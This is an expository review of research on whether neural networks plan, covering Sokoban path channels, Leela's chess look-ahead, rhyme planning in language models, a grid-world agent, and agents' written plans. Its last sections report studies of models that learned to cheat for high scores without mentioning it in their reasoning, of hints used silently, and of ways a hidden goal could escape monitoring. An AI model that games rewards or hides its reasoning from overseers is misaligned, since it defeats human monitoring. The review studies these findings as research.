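A probe can show that a network holds a plan without showing how the network formed it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of that process in the weights. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store future paths. Each channel holds one number for every square. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels hold moves that come soon and others hold later moves, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square at different times in different directions.

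To check these labels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from a single view of the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore seem to hold most of the long-term plan.

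The network builds a path in roughly four stages:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend each path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a path usually turns only when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing. The same kernels carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last squares, so another path can grow instead.
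4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two stages by interfering with them. In one level, a path growing backward from a target hit a wall, and the network switched to another path. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network extended the original path through the wall. In another level, a box had two equally good routes, and the network soon settled on one. When they cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

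The kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode which square a box reaches after a push in each direction. The network learned this from reward alone. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels and the same competition between directions in four other networks that they trained separately.

### Where the plan fails

The convolutional part of the network can process a board of any size, but its output stage accepts only the 10-by-10 boards it trained on. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage with probes that read the next move and tested the network on levels from a public collection. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It also solved zig-zag levels, which are long but simple, at every size up to 15 by 15, but failed from 16 by 16 on, no matter how long it waited.

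The later study of the network's weights suggests that it fails on slightly longer corridors, which a planner with unlimited memory would solve, because the signal holding a path together is too weak over long distances. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. Since strengthening its existing method for building paths was enough, the failure is not good evidence that the network had only memorized patterns from small boards.

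Taufeeque and colleagues could also predict an unusual mistake. The network's path channels don't record length, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route tends to connect first. They used this to make it take the longer one. Training penalized every step, so an observer who treats the network as a planner would expect it to compare the routes' lengths. For Sokoban, at least, knowing the mechanism helped them predict behavior that someone taking the intentional stance would have missed.

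### Does the Sokoban network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, and the levels where extra time helped weren't the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, does more work. In 2025, they called the network a mesa-optimizer and said it showed that such agents exist. They argued that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like values, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it.

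The later evidence makes some form of search likely. The network represents competing routes, and changing the signal from an obstacle changes which route remains. The network assigns no value to a route's length, but this matters less because breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, doesn't score complete routes either. It explores outward in all directions at the same rate and returns the first route that reaches the goal.

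To solve a level, the player has to choose a route for each box and also decide which box goes to which target, and in what order. Bush and colleagues saw the network change its assignment of boxes to targets, which suggests that it revises larger plans as well as single routes. The experiments don't establish that it compares two complete solutions before choosing. Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether numbers that mark targets and promising paths amount to one.

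### A future move in chess

Leela's policy network processes each position once, so researchers can't give it extra time. Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in difficult puzzles, such as one in which White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though the rook doesn't move there until the third move, counting both players' moves.

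They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. They then patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the other square that had the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the square of the first move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% only to about 37%.

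Jenner and colleagues did two experiments on attention heads, components that copy information from one square to another. The results make it less likely that h4 matters because of a pattern on the current board, without any representation of a future move. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Blocking that single connection had a much larger effect on average than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together, and in more than 10% of puzzles it lowered the log odds by over 1.5.

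Other heads copy information along the lines on which particular pieces move. In the example, Jenner and colleagues would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, so the network couldn't use what a rook there would attack. This kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to treat the square as if the piece were already there. A probe also identified the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

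The puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17% of the puzzles, so Leela may look ahead mainly in sharp tactical positions and rely on simpler rules elsewhere.

### From one line to several

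Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play and say they didn't test whether Leela compares several. Leela might therefore look ahead along one line without searching, like a chess player who sees a checkmate in two and considers nothing else.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz studies 609 puzzles that have two good first moves, each of which Leela chooses about half the time. When the two first moves led to later moves on different squares, disrupting the square of one later move often made Leela more likely to play the other first move. This would be expected if Leela weighed both lines by what they lead to. But the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and two learned patterns that support different moves could compete in a similar way without Leela evaluating the resulting positions.

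The same study extended the tests to longer lines. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, and a probe could decode the seventh only weakly. The head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information back from these later moves. It responded most strongly when a capture on the same square came just before the later move, whether early or late in the line. This suggests that Leela reuses a mechanism at different depths. But other heads mattered more in puzzles without a checkmate, and for some types of puzzle no single head mattered much. Cruz concludes that the results can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

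### What amortized planning would predict

A network that had learned a direct mapping from positions to good moves should play well in positions similar to its training data, and would not need to represent the moves that follow. The best-known candidate is the searchless chess program by Ruoss and colleagues. They trained it on about 15 billion move evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce. The network still doesn't fully match Stockfish.

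| Player | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Searchless network, 9 million weights | 88.9% |
| Searchless network, 136 million weights | 94.5% |
| Searchless network, 270 million weights | 95.4% |
| Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% |
| Leela's policy network alone | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations of tree search | 99.6% |

The improvement with size, like the improvement with depth, is consistent with both amortized planning and learned look-ahead. So is the remaining gap with Stockfish, because a network might fall short either by not looking ahead or by looking ahead less far than Stockfish does. The second explanation is plausible because Leela's policy network seems to look ahead in some puzzles but still solves many more with tree search.

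How a network was trained doesn't settle whether it plans, because training on a planner's answers can apparently produce a network that does some of the planning itself. According to Jenner and colleagues, the Leela network they studied was trained to reproduce the results of tree searches by an earlier model. If it had learned only a direct mapping from positions to moves, its activations at the square of a future move would probably not have such a large effect on its present move.

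Jenner and colleagues think this may also have happened in the network of Ruoss and colleagues, which has a similar design and strength, but they tested only Leela. Applying their patching method to the other network would test this most directly. Changing how knights move would be less informative, because it would also break look-ahead that relies on attention heads trained on normal knight moves. Unusual positions under the normal rules would separate the two possibilities better, because learned look-ahead could still work out some of the consequences.

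Amortized planning is a much weaker explanation for the Sokoban network, because nobody trained it to copy a planner and its plan develops while the board stays the same. Researchers can watch a path extend, reach a wall and then retract. The network learned its kernels during training, but it uses them to work out a new path when it acts.

### Which requirements the networks meet

The table applies the three strengths of mechanistic criterion to each network.

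| Network | Uses a world model | Represented plan causes action | Searches over alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network (DRC) | Yes, at least for how pushes move boxes | Yes | Probably, among routes for a box; unproven for complete solutions |
| Leela's policy network | Probably, for how pieces move and what they attack | Probably, in difficult puzzles | Some evidence, where two moves are about equally good |
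| Searchless chess network | Debatable | Untested | One move deep, because the program compares the scores |

The Sokoban network is the clearest case of a system that plans without having been designed to. It meets the requirement of a represented plan even if we reject the claim that it searches. Leela's entries apply only to the kinds of position that researchers selected, and its policy network might meet a requirement in some positions but not others. The searchless program makes its comparison in ordinary code outside the network, so the comparison provides little evidence about what the network learned.

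### Why other systems may differ

These networks are unusually easy to study. In the Sokoban network and Leela, every square of the board has its own activations, so researchers could guess where a plan would be. They also knew the rules and could calculate the best moves, so they knew what a correct plan should look like. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a clear label for 21 of the 96 channels in the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million weights.

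The games may encourage planning. The whole state is visible, the same action always has the same effect, and in Sokoban a careless push can't be undone. Training on these games rewards a network for working out a path before it moves. A system that can correct its mistakes, or that mostly meets familiar situations, may do well enough with simpler rules.

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC that played Mini PacMan, and in a more standard Sokoban network that keeps no state between moves. They say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Outside a game, a plan might concern a sentence, a file or a person's reaction. None of these has a fixed place in a network's activations, so an investigator would have to discover how the network represents them before testing whether it plans with them.

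## Experiments on the internals of language models

A language model writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a line break. The model computes each token from the text so far, so it could in principle write a whole poem without deciding anything in advance.

Rhyming couplets offer a simple test of whether a language model plans. The second line has to make sense and also end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model that plans would pick the rhyming word first and write toward it, while one that improvises would write most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Both methods could produce the same couplet, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which one it used.

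### "Rabbit" and "habit"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single numbers in a network's activations rarely have a clear meaning. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces Haiku's computation using 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular word. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and checked the result by turning those features up or down in Haiku itself.

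"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The earlier words changed too, dropping the "like a" that had led up to an animal. Suppressing the features for both words and boosting those for "green" changed the ending only when done at the line break.

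In another experiment, researchers inserted a representation of "rabbit" or "green" into Haiku's activations while it completed 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but makes sense with the new word at the end.

This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a word early and writes toward it, but it doesn't show how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or the substitute network may have lacked the right features. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

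### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two processes that occurred in Haiku. In forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. They say a model plans only if it does both.

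Backward planning matters because a model may represent a later word without using it to choose any other words. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". Removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin", but it would probably still write "is" next, since "is" fits any capital. Similarly, if a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning.

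Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun to choose the right article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, and features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely. In examples that models had got wrong, making the features five times stronger made "an" much more likely.

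One objection is that a model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also planned in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the number determines the verb and a stored phrase is less plausible. These cases meet their definition of planning, but the planned word comes immediately after the next word.

Couplets require a longer plan, and here the Qwen-3 models did less. In the larger ones, Hanna and Ameisen found a process that starts late:

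1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These make the model look back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound.
4. The sound raises the probability of words that rhyme.

The researchers then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. For comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without this change. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but this didn't make the new rhyme noticeably more likely. With the features still altered, a model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the line it had written under the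 alteration.

The largest model showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, it had an active feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", just before it wrote "in the night".

### One model that improvises and plans

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that represents a later word and that, when suppressed, removes that word and changes both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met all these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where information about sounds and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined to favor the word. Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to have improvised a couplet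 much like the one Haiku planned.

The same model did plan in some short programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote that number. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and left out the instruction to sort by the second element.

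They ran their method on 60 tasks that the model could solve and labeled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36 got neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later word already appeared in the prompt, so the model might only have been attending to it. In others, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, which shows that the model was disrupted but not that it had lost a plan.

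Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, Gemma-2-2B before instruction training. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it represented both the "2" from the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the representation of the minus sign, the model produced the correct formula. Instruction training may therefore help a model settle on the right plan rather than give it the ability to plan, though 13 tasks are too few to be confident of this.

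### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

If a model has chosen a rhyme by the line break, a probe should be able to detect it there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained such probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In couplets, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did far better than a guess based on how common each word is, but in ordinary text they did no better than that guess.

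In the largest model of each family, the probe also predicted the coming rhyme much more accurately at the line break than at the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. These results alone might suggest that large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

Ma and Rui then checked this with activation patching. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". They did the same at the last word of the line.

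| Model | Highest rate when patching the last word | Highest rate when patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | High in early layers, then drops around layer 30 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | Near zero |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

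Ma and Rui also replaced the activations at the line break in every layer at once, in case the information was spread over several layers. The rate was 67% for Gemma-3-27B, but still only 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. In those two models, the line break probably picks up the sound by attending to the rhyme word, but later computation doesn't use it from there, so the probes weren't detecting a plan that the models were using.

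The figure for Gemma-3-27B is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, because the experiment used only five pairs of lines. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui found the same difference between the three models in a separate test with many more lines, in which they added a direction for a new rhyme to the activations.

### Why the conclusions differ

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, several from the same families, and reached a much more general conclusion, that this kind of planning is universal.

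Their main method is steering. They subtracted a model's average activations on lines with one rhyme from its average activations on lines with another, then added the difference at a single token to shift the model from the first rhyme to the second. For example, Gemma2 9B completed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma3 27B agrees with Ma and Rui.

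| Study | Models | Main evidence | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing features at the line break | Plans in at least some poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing features for later words | Improvises on the carrot line |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | Swapping features for sounds, then comparing the lines | Larger models plan forward, with little backward planning |
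| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Steering, and regenerating the last word | All plan |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Patching the last word and the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is a little like replacing the word itself. A model that improvised would also rhyme with the replacement, because it would use that word when generating the rhyme. If an intervention there changes the rhyme, it therefore shows where the model gets the sound, but not when it chooses the rhyme.

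Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, and asked the model to complete the line without showing it the first one. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have carried some information that favored the rhyme. Part of this effect could come from the topic, since a line about illness may end in "sick" without any plan. But lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme favored that rhyme about as strongly, even though the rest of the first line was the same. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

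Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning is harder to pass than Maar and colleagues'. Hanna and Ameisen left the altered sound in place while the model completed the line, and checked whether the new words made a rhyme any more likely. If the sound is already pushing the model toward a rhyme, a small contribution from the new words may not show. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the new words could help. Their test can detect weaker backward planning, but a result slightly above chance is enough to pass it.

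Ma and Rui's result is compatible with some planning in the other models. A model could attend to "fright" before generating each word and choose words that make a rhyme easier, without storing anything at the line break. Maar and colleagues found a process partly like this in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the choice of words only at certain points, usually late in the line. In four examples, patching these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

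Together, the studies support the limited claim that in many models a coming rhyme influences a few of the words before it, and that some of the larger models store information about the rhyme at the line break and use it from there. The evidence that a model picks a particular word and builds the whole line around it comes mainly from Haiku. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, because Gemma2 9B does and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

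### An agent in a grid world

Moving to a goal is closer to what people usually mean by planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text map of a small grid, reasoned in writing, and chose one move at a time toward a goal square. All its moves were optimal in grids without walls, compared with about 67% in the most maze-like grids.

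The researchers checked whether the agent depended on familiar layouts by reflecting each grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. A planner should pass this test, but so should an agent that follows general rules about moving toward a goal and around walls.

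When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched a key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in about 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

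An observer who treated the agent as a planner trying only to reach the goal would predict most of its moves but miss this attraction to keys.

### Decoded maps and plans

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 75% of the time. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. A simpler linear probe was right only 39% of the time in a comparable test, so the information isn't easy to extract.

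An imprecise internal map of the grid might explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Two of the four directions are often equally good, so some wrong moves would be optimal even on an inaccurate map by chance, which makes this weaker evidence than it appears. Across all moves, about 87% of the agent's choices fitted the real grid, compared with 83% for the decoded map. The agent could still read the text of the grid when it chose, so it probably did not rely only on the decoded map.

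The researchers looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so its prediction of one move couldn't inform its prediction of the next. They compared activations from before and after the agent's written reasoning.

| Decoded information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each square | About 75% | About 60% |
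| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First four moves, all correct | Lower | Higher |
| First five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and all of the first five right about 0.1% of the time. But moves in a grid often repeat, so a decoder that detected only that the goal lay to the right could beat random guessing by predicting "right" five times. The results show that the activations contain information about the route, but this may be only its general direction.

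Reasoning seems to shift what the activations encode from the layout and the longer route to the next few moves. This may be because the model no longer needs to hold the route internally once it has written some of it down, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

As with most of the couplet models, the researchers decoded information that they could not show the agent used. They patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at the tokens the probes had read did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing the activations at the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. By contrast, Bush and colleagues could change the Sokoban network's route by changing the plan they had decoded. Nobody has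 yet shown that the plan decoded from GPT-OSS-20B causes its moves.

### From a rhyme to an objective in the world

Haiku's representation of "rabbit" meets the requirement that a plan be represented and cause an action. The evidence that Haiku searches is weaker. It represented two candidate words, and suppressing one led Haiku to use the other, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that it compared the lines each word would produce.

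The plan is also very small. Writing "rabbit" is both the action and the result, so Haiku doesn't have to predict how anything outside its own text will respond. An agent repairing a program, by contrast, has to anticipate what happens when it deletes a file and change its plan if the result is unexpected. Haiku's goal comes from the request for a rhyme, and the couplet ends after a few more words, so finding a planned word provides little evidence about whether a model has objectives that last beyond one answer.

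Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary language training may produce little planning. During that training, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct words before it. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction is still based on "an", so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" any harder to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from its earlier choices, so this training may encourage more planning. The Sokoban network was trained this way, but the couplet studies don't test whether such training makes language models plan further ahead.

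Researchers have taken only small steps toward harder tasks. In a small experiment by Maar and colleagues, Gemma3 27B's planned answer seemed to affect the form of a verb several tokens earlier. Ma and Rui extended the couplet test to the 70-billion-parameter scale with methods that need no extra model training, and they suggest trying prose, code and multi-step reasoning next. Tracing features requires more computation. Training a substitute network like the one used for Haiku takes days on a powerful processor even for a model of modest size, and few such networks are available for large open models.

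Longer tasks are also harder to study because there may be no single word to trace back from. If a hidden goal affected a model's advice throughout a conversation, no one token would reveal it. Hanna and Ameisen propose finding a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing which features led to it.

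## Written plans in reasoning text and agent programs

Many AI agents write their plans down. A language model often writes reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and this text may list the steps it is about to take. The software around the model may also store a plan in a file and show it to the model again later. A written plan is much easier to find than one in a network's activations, but it meets the requirement of a represented plan only if it helps cause the actions it describes.

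### How an agent works from a written plan

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, ordinary software that stores its text, runs the tools it asks for and feeds the results back. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe a run in which the model DeepSeek-R1 repaired a bug using a scaffold called SWE-agent:

1. **Goal.** The scaffold gave the model a description of the bug and asked it to fix it.
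2. **Written plan.** The scaffold's instructions listed four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and check the repair.
3. **Tool calls.** The model opened the file nanops.py, wrote a test, ran it and edited the file.
4. **Results.** The scaffold added the output of each call to the text that the model read before its next step.
5. **Adjustment.** The model ran a more thorough test, edited the file again to handle unusual cases, repeated the test and submitted its repair.

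Here the scaffold's designers wrote the plan, and the model adjusted its actions within that plan. Other scaffolds have the model write and revise the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes one that carries out the current step, shows the model the outcome and lets it rewrite the remaining steps. If a test showed that the bug was in a different file, the model could write a new plan that begins by opening that file.

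### The automated chief executive

For Carlsmith, merely writing out a plan on request isn't agentic planning, but the same text can become part of agentic planning if other software acts on it. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- Another generates plans that the first predicts will lead to high earnings.
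- A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- A fourth divides the plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

None of these systems needs to be trying to raise earnings in a way the judges would accept. Together, though, they plan agentically toward that objective, because the company designed the combination to plan.

Carlsmith thinks people could provide a useful check by doing some of the work, such as judging whether a plan is legal. He adds that their involvement may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does. Companies might also come under pressure to replace them as the other parts of the system get faster.

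### Goals and plans in readable sentences

If an agent's plans are in its files, people can read them before the agent acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes such agents much safer than other kinds of advanced AI. They use "language agent" to mean a language model with a scaffold that stores sentences serving as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The scaffold determines how each kind of sentence affects what the agent does.

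Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The scaffold records what the resident observes and prompts GPT-3.5 to score each memory's importance. The model then uses the important memories to write a plan for the day, which it can revise when something unexpected happens. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

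Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI by roughly a factor of ten. They start from a risk of about 10%, based on Carlsmith's estimates, and give two illustrative calculations that reduce it to 1.9% and 0.05%. Part of the reduction comes from how easy it is to detect and disable agents that plan to seek power. That part depends on whether the written plan is the one that guides the agent.

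They also expect a written goal to keep an agent from mistaking a means for an end. They argue that an agent that knows keys are only useful for opening chests will collect no more keys than it needs. The GPT-OSS-20B agent described earlier is evidence against this, because it sometimes picked up a key it didn't need.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that the underlying model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that nobody tells the model its output is controlling an agent. They add that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long-term plan it would have to store information in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first part of this reply doesn't fit a coding agent like the one above, because its instructions are to edit files and run tests. The second part is stronger, but a model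 could word each day's innocent-looking plan to serve the same hidden goal without storing anything about that goal.

### Testing whether the text matters

An investigator can test whether a written plan guides an agent by editing the plan and checking whether the agent's actions change to match. Suppose an agent's file contains the plan "copy the photos to drive D, then delete the originals". The investigator changes D to E and lets the agent continue. If it copies the photos to E, the text is probably guiding it. If it still copies them to D, something else is guiding it. If it stops with an error, the edit may only have confused it.

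*CASE* (2026) shows two possible routes from an instruction Z to an answer Y in a diagram. In the chain Z → X → Y, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning text X. The shortcut Z → Y bypasses the text. *CASE* proposes weakening the shortcut through training and by preventing the model from attending directly to the instruction while it writes the answer, so that the answer has to depend more on the text.

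Many experiments measure only whether a model does worse after its reasoning text is edited. A worse result could mean that the model uses the text or that the edited text confused it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which each edit has a known target answer and counts as a success only if the model switches to that answer.

### Hints that models don't mention

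Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models similar questions with and without a biasing feature, such as a user saying "I think the answer is (B)". The feature affected the answers, but the reasoning text didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this contradicts the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts. But an agent that reads web pages or messages can easily encounter someone's opinion.

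Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models needed their written reasoning by changing the reasoning instead of the question. They made models answer early or removed steps. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they studied only one family of models, in which a model with 13 billion weights depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. The larger models could perhaps do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

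Chen and colleagues (2025) used a hint test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. In this test, the investigator adds a clue to the prompt and, if the model switches to the answer the clue suggests, checks whether its reasoning mentions the clue. Later papers summarize the results differently. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, say that models mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where cheating could earn a high score. The models learned to cheat but in most cases almost never mentioned it, according to a summary in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

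These results show that reasoning text can leave out an important influence, but an incomplete plan can still guide action. A traveler can follow the written plan "take the train, then walk" even if it doesn't mention that a friend suggested the train. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It adds that a model may mention a hint that had no effect, for example while checking its answer.

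Newer hint tests give higher faithfulness rates, though these depend on how researchers count. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 69.7% of responses were faithful under one classification method and 82.6% under another. By a keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers, so the reasoning text is much more informative than the answer a user sees.

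Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues detected this in frontier models through contradictions, such as answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper also found cases where the reasoning stated nothing false but left out too much for a reader to predict what the model would do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it is less reliable for detecting misbehavior.

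### When a model needs to write things down

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything, as a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out about Chen and colleagues' results. The model can notice the hint within a single pass through its layers, which produces one token. Working out how to deceive its developers without getting caught might take many steps, each depending on the last, so the model might have to do some of that work in text.

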